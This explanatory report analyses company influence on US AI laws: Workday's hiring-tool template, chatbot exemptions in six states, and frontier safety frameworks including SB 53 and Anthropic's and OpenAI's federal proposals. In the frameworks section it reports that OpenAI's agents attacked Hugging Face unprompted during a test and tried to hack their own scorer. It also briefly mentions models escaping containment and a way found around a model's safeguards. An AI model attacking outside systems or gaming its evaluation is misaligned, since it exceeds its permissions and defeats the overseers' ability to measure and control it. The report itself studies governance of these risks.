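| How the employer uses the score | "Controlling factor" | "Substantial factor" |
|---|---|---|
| The seller modifies the software to reject low scorers automatically | Applies | Applies |
| The recruiter reads only the top 100 | Probably doesn't apply | Probably applies |
| The recruiter reads all 1,000 and uses the score to break a tie | Doesn't apply | Open to argument |
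| The recruiter never looks at the score | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

The template's threshold also depended on how a company built, marketed or modified the tool, not on how an employer used it. If an employer pasted applications into a general-purpose chatbot and rejected everyone it ranked low, the law might not apply, because nobody had designed or sold that chatbot to control hiring decisions.

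Because of the threshold, an employer could miss signs of discrimination. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 applicants are white and 400 are Black, and the top 100 contains 72 white and 28 Black applicants. The recruiter then reads 12 per cent of the white applicants' forms and 7 per cent of the Black applicants' forms. The second rate is 58 per cent of the first, and American regulators treat anything below 80 per cent as a rough warning sign of discrimination. Anyone with the scores could work this out in minutes, but Workday's template would probably not require the employer to do so.

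### Six states with matching text

The Record found the threshold, in nearly identical wording, in bills from at least six states in early 2024. The evidence connecting Workday to those bills is much stronger for some than for others.

| State | Date introduced | Known link to Workday |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 8 January | Matching text |
| Washington | 8 January | The sponsor said he worked with Workday and other technology companies |
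| Connecticut | 7 February | Workday sent its template to the sponsor, who considered its ideas |
| Rhode Island | 7 February | Matching text; Workday said it did not lobby there on AI governance |
| Illinois | 8 February | Matching text; Workday said it did not lobby there on AI governance |
| California | 15 February | Workday said it had contributed to the bill's development |

Workday's denial about Rhode Island and Illinois could be true even if the wording of the bills there came from its template. Legislators copy bills from one another, and those who had the template shared it widely. It may have spread through the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, but Workday's known presentation to the group can't explain the matching text because it took place on 1 March, after sponsors had introduced all six bills.

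Lobbying didn't always produce a bill. In October 2023, Chandler Morse, a Workday vice president, urged Maryland legislators to agree on a common model with other states. When The Record published its findings, nobody had introduced such a bill in Maryland.

### Workday's defence and its break with California

Workday defended the threshold by distinguishing a decision that AI controls from one in which an informed person uses AI's suggestions, stays in control and answers for the result. The distinction is sensible in principle, because a law covering every program with some influence on hiring might apply to a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience, and the paperwork would do little for anyone. But a person controls only the decisions they make. In the warehouse example, the recruiter chose among 100 people and had no part in rejecting the other 900.

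The company called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and pointed out that California's attorney general and Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance. Critics replied that state offices lack the staff, and often the expertise, to police AI in every workplace. Laufer's slides also recommend "tried-and-true" assessments but give no example of one that caught a biased tool.

The slides make a better case for splitting duties between AI developers and the employers that use their tools. A developer knows how it trained the tool but can't see an employer's data or settings, while the employer knows its applicants but not how the tool was trained. Each would have to assess its own part. An independent auditor could be useful because neither company has all the information.

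Workday later changed its position on AB 2930, the California bill it had helped to develop, from "endorse" to "support if amended" because of changes legislators had made, according to Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill*. Morse called it "disappointing". A company that helps shape a bill can still lose control of it once amendments begin, so the matching text of February 2024 is poor evidence of what Workday would have accepted by the end.

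### Colorado and Connecticut in 2026

Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers and large businesses to take reasonable steps against discrimination, assess risks regularly and publish detailed disclosures. The law was never properly tested. It was due to take effect in June 2026, but in April the attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the US Justice Department sued, according to Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026).

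A Senate committee unanimously approved a much narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on 5 May. It would mainly require businesses to disclose when automated technology makes a major decision about someone, and to give more information on request if the decision goes against that person. A task force appointed by the governor had written almost all of the bill in meetings that were not fully public. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended the task force, and the chamber's president was a member. But a consumer health advocate was also a member, and she called the text a compromise with concessions on all sides.

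Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the original law and the replacement. He described the new bill as "whittled down to no testing, no requirements", and blamed the "massive amounts of money" technology companies had spent and the federal government's change of direction. He won one change to the task force's draft, which had given companies up to 90 days to correct a violation. The bill gives them 60 days, and the right to correct violations ends in 2030 unless legislators renew it.

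Connecticut chose the broader threshold. Its SB 5, signed on 27 May 2026, applies when an employer uses an automated tool as a "substantial factor" in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, according to LexisNexis (2026). From October 2027, employers must tell applicants and workers in advance the tool's trade name, its purpose, the data it uses and how it will assess that data. The warehouse applicants would therefore learn that software was scoring them, but not that it selected Black applicants at 58 per cent of the white rate, because the notice doesn't have to include selection rates.

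Connecticut's law also provides that using AI is no defence to a discrimination claim, but courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing. Employers therefore have a reason to test, though no one kind of test guarantees them protection.

Neither the Colorado bill's main duty nor Connecticut's notice depends on an impact assessment. In 2024, the main debate was whether companies or outsiders should check hiring tools. In 2026, Colorado's legislators were close to dropping the checks.

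### Whether audits and assessments work

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires the independent audits that Workday's template left out. Employers must have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

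Those numbers don't prove widespread violations, because employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law, has concluded that its tool falls outside it, or uses no such tool. Nearly all the published audits reported results above the 80 per cent warning line. That may be because most tools are fair, or because employers with bad results were more likely to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

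New York's experience shows that an audit requirement can fail before any audit begins if companies decide for themselves whether they need one. Adding audits to Workday's template while keeping its threshold could easily lead to the same result. New York's experience provides little evidence, however, about whether a well-run audit detects bias.

LexisNexis describes a study by Stanford researchers of one hiring algorithm, covering 4 million applications for 1,700 job postings at 150 employers. About 26 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 15 per cent of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the algorithm put their group at a disadvantage by the standards of federal employment law. A statistical disadvantage doesn't prove illegal discrimination, since an employer may be able to justify it. But it appeared at only some positions, so a developer's single assessment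 of its algorithm could easily miss it, and an audit has to check the results job by job to find it.

No comparable evidence supports companies' self-assessments. These may well help a careful employer notice problems, and they cost less than audits. But an employer that finds a 58 per cent selection rate in its own figures has an obvious reason to downplay it.

### The exemption for chatbots inside other services

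In early 2026, legislators in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho considered chatbot bills that closely resembled an Oregon law. The bills typically required a chatbot to remind people regularly that it is not human, avoid encouraging suicidal thoughts and protect children from sexual content. Transformer found that all of them except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service.

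The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026) defined a regulated chatbot as one that is open to the public and "primarily simulates human conversation". It listed six exclusions, including one for any "feature within another software application", website or program "that is not a conversational artificial intelligence service". Others covered tools for developers, tools limited to a narrow topic and voice assistants on electronic devices.

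By late March, Hawaii's bill had the same six exclusions in the same order. Mick Tobin, co-founder of the Young People's Alliance, quoted them in testimony filed with the Hawaii State Legislature (2026). Snapchat's My AI sits at the top of a teenager's list of chats and remembers earlier conversations, but Tobin thought Snapchat could have it excluded by calling it a feature within a social media app, and that Instagram's Meta AI could be excluded in the same way.

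At a House hearing on 18 March, transcribed in Civil Beat's *House Standing Committee on Economic Development & Technology* (2026), Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition said that the bill would exempt Google's Gemini and Meta AI. But Representative Greggor Ilagan, who chaired the committee, read the text as covering ChatGPT and Gemini. He asked a lawyer from the state's consumer protection office, who didn't know.

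Part of the confusion may come from grammar, because the words "that is not a conversational artificial intelligence service" can describe either the larger program or the feature inside it. If they describe the larger program, a chatbot inside Instagram is exempt because Instagram is not a chatbot, but if they describe the feature, no chatbot is exempt. A company would naturally argue for the first reading. Gemini's standalone app looks like a regulated chatbot on either reading, while Gemini inside Google Docs could be exempt on the first.

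There was a good reason for some exemption. Google told Hawaii's senators that Google Maps uses generative AI to help people find places and that Gemini summarises documents in Google Docs. Few parents would think a map needs a suicide protocol. But a rule that exempts any chatbot built into another product treats Google Maps and My AI alike, even though only My AI is likely to become a child's confidant.

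### What Google asked for in Hawaii

Transformer reported that Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions or Google's role in writing the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill. He described Google as "consistent on what they want to see" when it works with lawmakers on individual provisions.

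Hawaii has the fullest public record of those requests. Google's testimony of 10 February supports the bill and proposes specific wording changes. It is in the same hearing file as the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). Two Senate committees then amended the bill, as they explained in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (2026). The table follows six of Google's requests to the final text, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

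| Google's request | Senate committees' response | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Remind users every three hours, not every hour | Agreed | Hourly for known minors, unless a disclaimer is always visible |
| Remove a duty to prevent suicidal content, as duplicating another duty | Agreed, calling it duplicative | Requires a protocol for responding to suicidal prompts |
| Remove wording that covered chatbots integrated into other platforms | "Clarified" the definition | New definition, with no exemption for such chatbots |
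| Leave out people who use a chatbot without an account | "Clarified" the definition | Leaves them out |
| Remove a section that Google said allowed private lawsuits | Made violations an unfair business practice | Rules out private lawsuits |
| Give companies a year to prepare | Delayed the duties until July 2027 | Took effect on approval |

Google clearly influenced the Senate's version, but the committees also took suggestions from the attorney general and the consumer protection office, and they added limits on the use of children's data that Google had not requested. The final law adopted Google's position on accounts and private lawsuits, but not on the hourly reminders or the delay.

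This record shows that Google proposed amendments, but not that it wrote the bill. In its February testimony, Google asked senators to delete wording about integrated chatbots. That deletion would have narrowed the bill in much the same way as the exemption. But neither that testimony nor Google's submission of 4 March, filed alongside the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026), contains the wording of the exemption. Tobin told legislators that companies like Google were "likely" pushing the exemption across the country. The lists in Colorado and Hawaii are identical, so they very probably came from a common source, but the match doesn't show what that source was.

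The technology industry was also divided over the bill. NetChoice, a trade association, praised the bill's disclosure and crisis rules but opposed it overall, partly because its definitions might cover tutoring and medical triage tools. In testimony filed with the Hawaii State Legislature (2026), NetChoice also warned that making companies' safety protocols public would help people evade them. CCIA (2026), another technology trade association, wrote on 1 April to oppose the bill. A later House committee report from the Hawaii State Legislature (2026) listed Google in support and CCIA against.

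The Senate's version banned the use of children's data for targeted advertising. In March, Google proposed a definition of "targeted advertising" that would have narrowed the ban by excluding adverts based on what a person does within the operator's own websites and apps. Under that definition, a company with a search engine, a video site and a chatbot could have used a great deal of information. Representative Ikaika Hussey told Google's representative, Nahelani Parsons, that such adverts were exactly what he thought of as targeted advertising. Parsons said she would have to check the reasoning, and that Google would prefer to drop the data rules altogether.

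Hawaii's final law contains no advertising rule. Google and several trade groups wanted it removed, but by then the state's consumer protection office did too. The office had first asked for the data limits, but later concluded that they belonged in a general privacy law, which the state did not have.

### Who can enforce the rules

Transformer found that all six bills limited how victims could take legal action, and that the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general. Companies have long argued that private lawsuits encourage frivolous claims. Jaisimha, a former product manager at Microsoft and Amazon, told the Hawaii committee that the prospect of being sued had been useful at those companies, because lawyers reviewed new features for possible liability before launch and this changed what the companies built. He suggested limiting claims to people who had suffered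 an actual injury, as Oregon and Washington do.

In February, Google objected in writing to a section on the ground that it allowed private lawsuits. But when Hussey asked at the March hearing whether Google would object to allowing them, Parsons said she would need to find out.

If only the state can sue, it needs staff who understand the technology. Hawaii's consumer protection office asked for $450,000 to hire a technologist, a lawyer and an investigator, saying its staff could not draft precise subpoenas about AI systems without technical help. The final law includes no money for these hires. It requires companies to send annual reports to the health department, but the consumer protection office must investigate any violations with the expertise it already has.

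The bills also shield the developer of an AI model when another company uses the model to build a chatbot. Aidgentic, a small automation firm, opposed Hawaii's bill over this shield, arguing that small firms building on the models would be liable for faults only the large developers can fix. It described the technical problem fairly, but a small firm can still choose which model to use and whether to offer a companion to children. Hawaii kept the shield, which protects Google when someone else builds a companion on Gemini but not when Google offers one itself.

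### How a company knows that a user is a child

Suppose a 14-year-old mentions to a chatbot that they have a ninth-grade maths test tomorrow. The legal test for knowing a user's age determines whether the chatbot's operator owes this child any special protection.

If the child has no account, Arizona's bill would have given no protection, because its rules for minors applied only to "an account holder who is a minor". Hawaii's law wouldn't count the child as a "user" either, since it defines a user as someone with an account or profile. If the child has an account with a false adult birthday, Hawaii's extra rules apply only if the operator has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, and one remark about a maths test might not be enough. Tobin wanted the standard to be what an operator "should reasonably know", which would make it harder for operators to ignore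 such clues.

The industry objected to stricter tests on privacy grounds. Bagchi argued that there is "no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive", and the Chamber of Progress thought that even Hawaii's test could push companies to check ages or collect too much behavioural data. The argument is serious because a company has to examine adults too in order to find the children among its users, and a database of identity documents would attract thieves. Hawaii's legislators accepted part of this argument and wrote in the final law that regulation should avoid forcing companies to collect identity documents.

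However, a test based on actual knowledge rewards companies for not finding out users' ages. The law Colorado enacted, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), instead requires operators to use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate the age of account holders and other users, which would include the 14-year-old with no account. Colorado accepted some loss of privacy to find more children, and operators' choice of methods will determine how much is lost.

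Legislators can avoid part of this trade-off by applying a protection to everyone. Hawaii's suicide protocol, for instance, applies to users of all ages, so an operator can follow it without knowing anyone's age.

### How the six bills ended

Most of the states had chatbot laws by the summer. The table is based on Transformer's mid-March comparison and *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a survey of what states had passed by June.

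| State | Exemption for chatbots in other services, March | Public support from Google, per Transformer | Outcome by mid-July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Yes | None reported | Law signed 29 May |
| Hawaii | Yes | Yes | Law signed 14 July |
| Arizona | Yes | Yes | Not among states with a chatbot law in June |
| Georgia | No | None reported | Passed a chatbot law |
| Nebraska | Yes | Yes | Passed a chatbot law, although LB 1185 had stalled in March |
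| Idaho | Yes | None reported | Passed a chatbot law |

Colorado, Nebraska and Idaho regulate any public AI service that primarily simulates conversation, whether or not its maker designed it as a companion. Eichen and Leong call this the broadest approach states have taken. Colorado's legislators fought over what to exempt. In May a Senate committee adopted a much narrower exemption than the original for chatbots inside other programs. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) excluded features of social media platforms and anything designed to simulate emotional companionship from the exemption. This version would exempt a chatbot in Google Maps but not Snapchat's My AI.

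Georgia's and Arizona's bills also differed in how they protected children. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) lists Georgia's SB 540 among bills requiring age verification and Arizona's HB 2311 among those requiring parental consent or monitoring tools. The six bills were a small share of the 98 chatbot bills the Forum was tracking in 34 states.

Hawaii's governor signed SB 3001 as Act 248 (Green, 2026, *Gov. Msg. No. 1350*) after legislators dropped the disputed exemption and rewrote the scope. The law now applies to an "AI companion", defined as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. My AI is no longer exempt just because it is part of Snapchat.

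But the definition joins those three behaviours with "and", so a chatbot that remembers a teenager's secrets and discusses them every night may fall outside the law if it never asks an emotional question unprompted. Its operator could remove that one behaviour and keep the rest. This might make the product a little safer, but the law would then not require the operator to provide a suicide protocol.

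### A weak test compared with no test

For tools inside its threshold, Workday's template made a company's own procedure the test of compliance. An employer still had to write an assessment, which a regulator could later request and dispute. Under the chatbot exemption, a chatbot's maker would not have to write an assessment or file a report, so a regulator might have nothing to examine until a child was hurt.

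The effects on competitors differ too. Any maker of hiring software could use Workday's threshold by keeping a person in the process, so the template favoured one way of selling such software more than it favoured Workday. The exemption for chatbots inside other services would have favoured companies that already own popular apps. Meta, for example, could have put a chatbot in Instagram without the duties a start-up would have faced for offering the same chatbot on its own.

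The evidence of authorship is stronger for Workday, which wrote a template, sent it to a legislator and acknowledged helping with California's bill. For the chatbot exemption, the public record shows that a company supported several bills and asked for a narrower scope in one of them, but nobody has shown who wrote the exemption.

The remedies are also different. Legislators could improve Workday's template by requiring an outside auditor, provided they also stopped employers from deciding whether the law applied to them. An auditor would not fix the chatbot exemption, because an exempt company would have no duties for the auditor to check. Legislators would have to change the definition, as Hawaii did, and then test the new one against real products before passing it.

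## AI developers' own safety frameworks as statute

Under Workday's template, a company would have written its own assessment of its hiring software. California has since passed a similar law for the largest AI developers, which must write and publish their own safety rules and pay a penalty if they break them. These rules began as voluntary company policy. In 2026, two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, proposed federal versions of the law.

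### What a framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches by September 2025, according to Anthropic (2025).

A developer chooses the tests, the scores that count as dangerous and the safeguards in its own safety framework. If it thinks its next model might help someone build a biological weapon, for example, the framework would name that risk and describe a test, such as asking people with no scientific training to plan an experiment with the model's help. It would also set a dangerous score and list what the developer will do if the model reaches it, such as adding filters, restricting access or delaying the release.

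Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* (2025), a short outline for a law, lists the minimum contents of a developer's safety framework. Developers would have to state which models their framework covers, how they will assess and reduce the risks, how they can amend the framework, which officer is responsible and how employees can raise concerns. The outline doesn't specify any test or level of danger.

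### How company policy became state law

In 2024 Anthropic sought changes to SB 1047, the California bill on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. A letter quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* argued that developers were still working out how best to prevent catastrophes. It asked the state to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of deciding beforehand which precautions they should take.

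The following year, the US Senate considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the ban and called for a national transparency standard. He noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their safety policies although no federal law required it, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

California acted first. Newsom had asked a group of academics and industry experts for advice, and they recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53, which became law in 2025, relies on disclosure and lets developers choose the technical methods. The table compares Anthropic's outline with the bill's duties as described in the company's endorsement.

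| Subject | Anthropic's 2025 outline | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write, follow and publish one | Write and publish one, and keep its commitments |
| New models | Publish a summary of tests and safeguards at release | Publish a summary of risk assessments before release |
| Safety incidents | No reporting duty listed | Report critical incidents to the state within 15 days |
| Models used only inside the company | No duty listed | Give the state confidential summaries of risk assessments |
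| Whistleblowers | Describe the company's process and protections | Legal protection for employees |
| Enforcement | Penalties, with 30 days to correct a violation | Monetary penalties |

SB 53 and Anthropic's safety framework have the same core, but SB 53 requires more. The overlap doesn't show that Anthropic drafted the bill. Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". If so, legislators could have found the same ideas on several companies' websites.

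Anthropic gained something from SB 53. It argued that, without a law, competition might push developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure. Under SB 53, a rival can't save money by disclosing nothing. The public benefits from that too, so Anthropic's interest is no reason to reject the law.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed, and Anthropic backed both, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The Illinois bill differs mainly in requiring independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. An audit can catch a developer that ignores its own framework, which an outsider could easily miss by reading only the published document.

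### A duty to follow your own plan

A statute could write one company's method into law by ordering every developer to adopt Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, including its tests and thresholds. SB 53 instead lets each developer write its own framework, so a competitor that prefers other tests can use them. The competitor's added burden is writing the framework and keeping the promises in it.

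But this freedom can reward developers for promising little. For example, one developer, Fir, might promise that outside biologists will test each new model for six weeks before release, while another, Hazel, promises a one-day multiple-choice quiz. If Fir releases a model after five weeks of testing, it has broken its commitment and may owe a penalty, but Hazel complies after one day. Fir's lawyers would probably advise it to promise less next time.

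An auditor can fix this only with the power to judge the plan itself. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, addresses this problem. It began in June 2026 as a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Section 111 of that draft would require large developers to publish a framework and section 112 would require a third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. The auditor would assess whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate, meaning that it reduces catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Hazel's quiz might fail this test, but two honest auditors could easily disagree about how the benefits and risks compare.

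### Whether frameworks reduce risk

The evidence that frameworks prevent harm is weak. To measure their effect, researchers would need to compare developers that have frameworks with similar developers that don't, but most leading American developers already have one.

OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows that a framework isn't enough to keep models under control. During a test, the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. They also tried to hack the system that was scoring them, according to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). The framework may have prevented other accidents, but there is no way to count them. The incident also happened during testing, whereas Anthropic's 2025 outline focused on what a developer must do before releasing a model.

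Published frameworks let outsiders check what a company says it will do. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that comparable disclosures give researchers, governments and competitors a factual basis for later oversight. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, also warns that a developer writes both the framework and the report, and decides what to black out as a trade secret. Amodei conceded that in Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball singled out.

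Developers' practice has changed since states began to copy it. In June 2026, nine months after endorsing SB 53, Anthropic said that transparency alone was no longer enough. It cited Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. The company now wants developers to publish regular reports on their overall risk and to have outsiders review them. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), it has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's.

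A law based on the practices of 2025 doesn't require any of these additions. If Anthropic writes one into its framework, SB 53 can hold the company to it, but the company can more easily drop a step it leaves out. Developers can also weaken their frameworks. Anthropic's 2025 outline would require a developer to explain how it can amend its framework, but wouldn't stop the developer from raising the score that counts as dangerous just before a new model reaches it.

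### What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a federal plan published on 10 June, goes well beyond disclosure. It proposes that developers test their most powerful models, publish the results, hire at least one qualified independent evaluator and protect their systems against theft. The government could block or deter releases that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and penalties would depend on a company's global revenue.

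Anthropic's proposed rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the level in SB 53. The developer would also need more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The Obernolte-Trahan discussion draft used only revenue to define a large developer, so a laboratory with billions of dollars in funding and no product on sale would escape its heaviest duties. Anthropic's spending test would cover such a laboratory.

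Anthropic also wanted governments and industry to set standards for evaluators, and said Congress should override state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own plan. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that people would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Four months later, safety-minded critics complained that the company was asking for too little.

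### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June plan, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The two documents differ on several important points.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it proved that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). California uses the same numbers, but mainly to define the risks that a developer must plan for.

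The word "imminent" also sets a higher bar than "significant risk" in the June plan. Suppose tests show that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but the work would take eight months. The risk is foreseeable, yet a judge might decide that it isn't imminent.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically check developers and their models. The draft sets no standards or licensing requirements for these evaluators. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that they could therefore certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

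The draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rule would stop a developer from withholding a fee after a bad report, but it doesn't seem to stop the developer from hiring someone else the next year, so an evaluator that hopes for repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

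The Commerce Department couldn't halt a model itself. It would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator had said. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge could still consider that harm, but the draft's wording favors the developer.

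Anthropic's draft would preempt state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, including the main duties in SB 53, but would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. The FRONTIER Act would preempt much the same laws, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than it is now.

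The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could strengthen the rules, and the states would have lost their power to fill the gap. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic itself said that regulators should be able to update rules as AI develops. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

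This last clause seems the hardest to defend, because no federal agency could tighten the standard for evaluators if they turned out to be too lenient. By contrast, judges could interpret a badly drafted threshold sensibly, and good evaluators might do careful work without a licence.

Hashim also praised the draft's provisions on company security, which he thought improved on the FRONTIER Act, and its measures for handling a model that breaks out of its containment and the risks of AI that automates AI research. He still judged the bill weaker overall.

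### Why Anthropic might want a high bar

In June 2026 the government restricted Anthropic's models after Amazon reported that its researchers had found a possible way around the safeguards on Fable, a version of Mythos. Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Four House members, including Obernolte, asked the Commerce Department what risk had justified the restriction, according to Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. Just Security, a law and policy publication, wrote that it wasn't clear why the government had singled out Anthropic.

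A company in that position has an understandable reason to want a judge involved. Every AI developer and its customers would benefit from protection against an arbitrary ban. But the same protection could delay a justified ban, and the clause on deference would apply even if the Commerce Department had acted carefully.

Anthropic showed the same preference over a planned Senate bill. Two Republican senators and one Democrat had almost agreed on the bill when disagreements with Anthropic held it up, according to a Newsquawk summary of reporting by Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet. Anthropic wanted a stricter rule on public disclosure of risks but weaker enforcement, objecting to an ongoing power for the Commerce Department to seek injunctions, so it was not simply opposing regulation.

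### Anthropic's defence and promised changes

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length. Cimino said congressional offices had wanted to know what the June plan could look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like to see in law.

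Cimino promised to revise the preemption language to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. That would answer part of the complaint about rigid rules, since states could act even if the Commerce Department couldn't. He also said that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass an AI law without limits on state regulation. This is probably true, and a weaker bill that passes can do more than a strong bill that fails. But this is a better reason to concede preemption during negotiations than to offer it at the start.

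Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to decide quickly whether to block a model in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace dangers. He accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used", and added that the government would keep its national security powers and export controls. The workplace comparison partly favours the critics because, as Mowshowitz noted, the government can get a temporary order against an imminent workplace danger without first notifying the other side. He wanted the same for AI models, with the developer taking the model down first and arguing its case afterwards.

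Cimino defended the harm thresholds as existing California standards but said it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. Mowshowitz agreed that the thresholds had always been a compromise between the industry and people worried about AI, and argued that the balance of power had changed since California set them.

On 7 December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he hadn't read it and that his team had gone further than intended by producing a complete document, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He agreed that the preemption language was too broad, said that Anthropic's position on regulation was unchanged and promised to join the lobbying personally.

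His account is plausible because legislators often ask companies for wording. But a congressional office that received the draft in September or October couldn't have known that Anthropic's chief executive hadn't read it, and would have seen it as the company's proposed text, which the office could copy.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its federal plan on 2 June 2026, eight days before Anthropic's. It proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would base a national law on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, then preempt state laws on the same risks. Khan reproduces the plan and comments on each provision.

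The plan would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. For example, if developers submitted six models and CAISI could finish only four evaluations in the time allowed, the other two could be released without a completed federal evaluation.

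OpenAI's plan has stronger provisions on auditors than Anthropic's leaked draft, because CAISI would certify the assessors and write the standards for them. Its provisions on dangerous models are weaker, since the leaked draft at least provides a route to a court order. OpenAI would keep companies liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, but Khan points out that liability after a catastrophe doesn't undo it.

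| Proposal | Standards for evaluators | Stopping a release | State laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June plan | Governments and industry set them | Government can block or deter it | Displaced only by an equally strong federal law |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | None | Commerce Department can ask a court | Displaced, with no state power to suspend a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Standards and licences | No power to block in the June discussion draft | Displaced, for three years in the June discussion draft |
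| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI sets them and certifies assessors | CAISI can only recommend changes | Displaced once a federal law exists |

The three-year limit reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) is a useful safeguard. If the federal system worked badly, states would get their powers back without having to persuade Congress to repeal anything.

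The timing of preemption is a serious problem in OpenAI's plan. Congress can displace state law in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests and certify assessors. Khan warns of a gap when state law is gone and the federal replacement doesn't work yet. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until CAISI has shown it can evaluate models on time.

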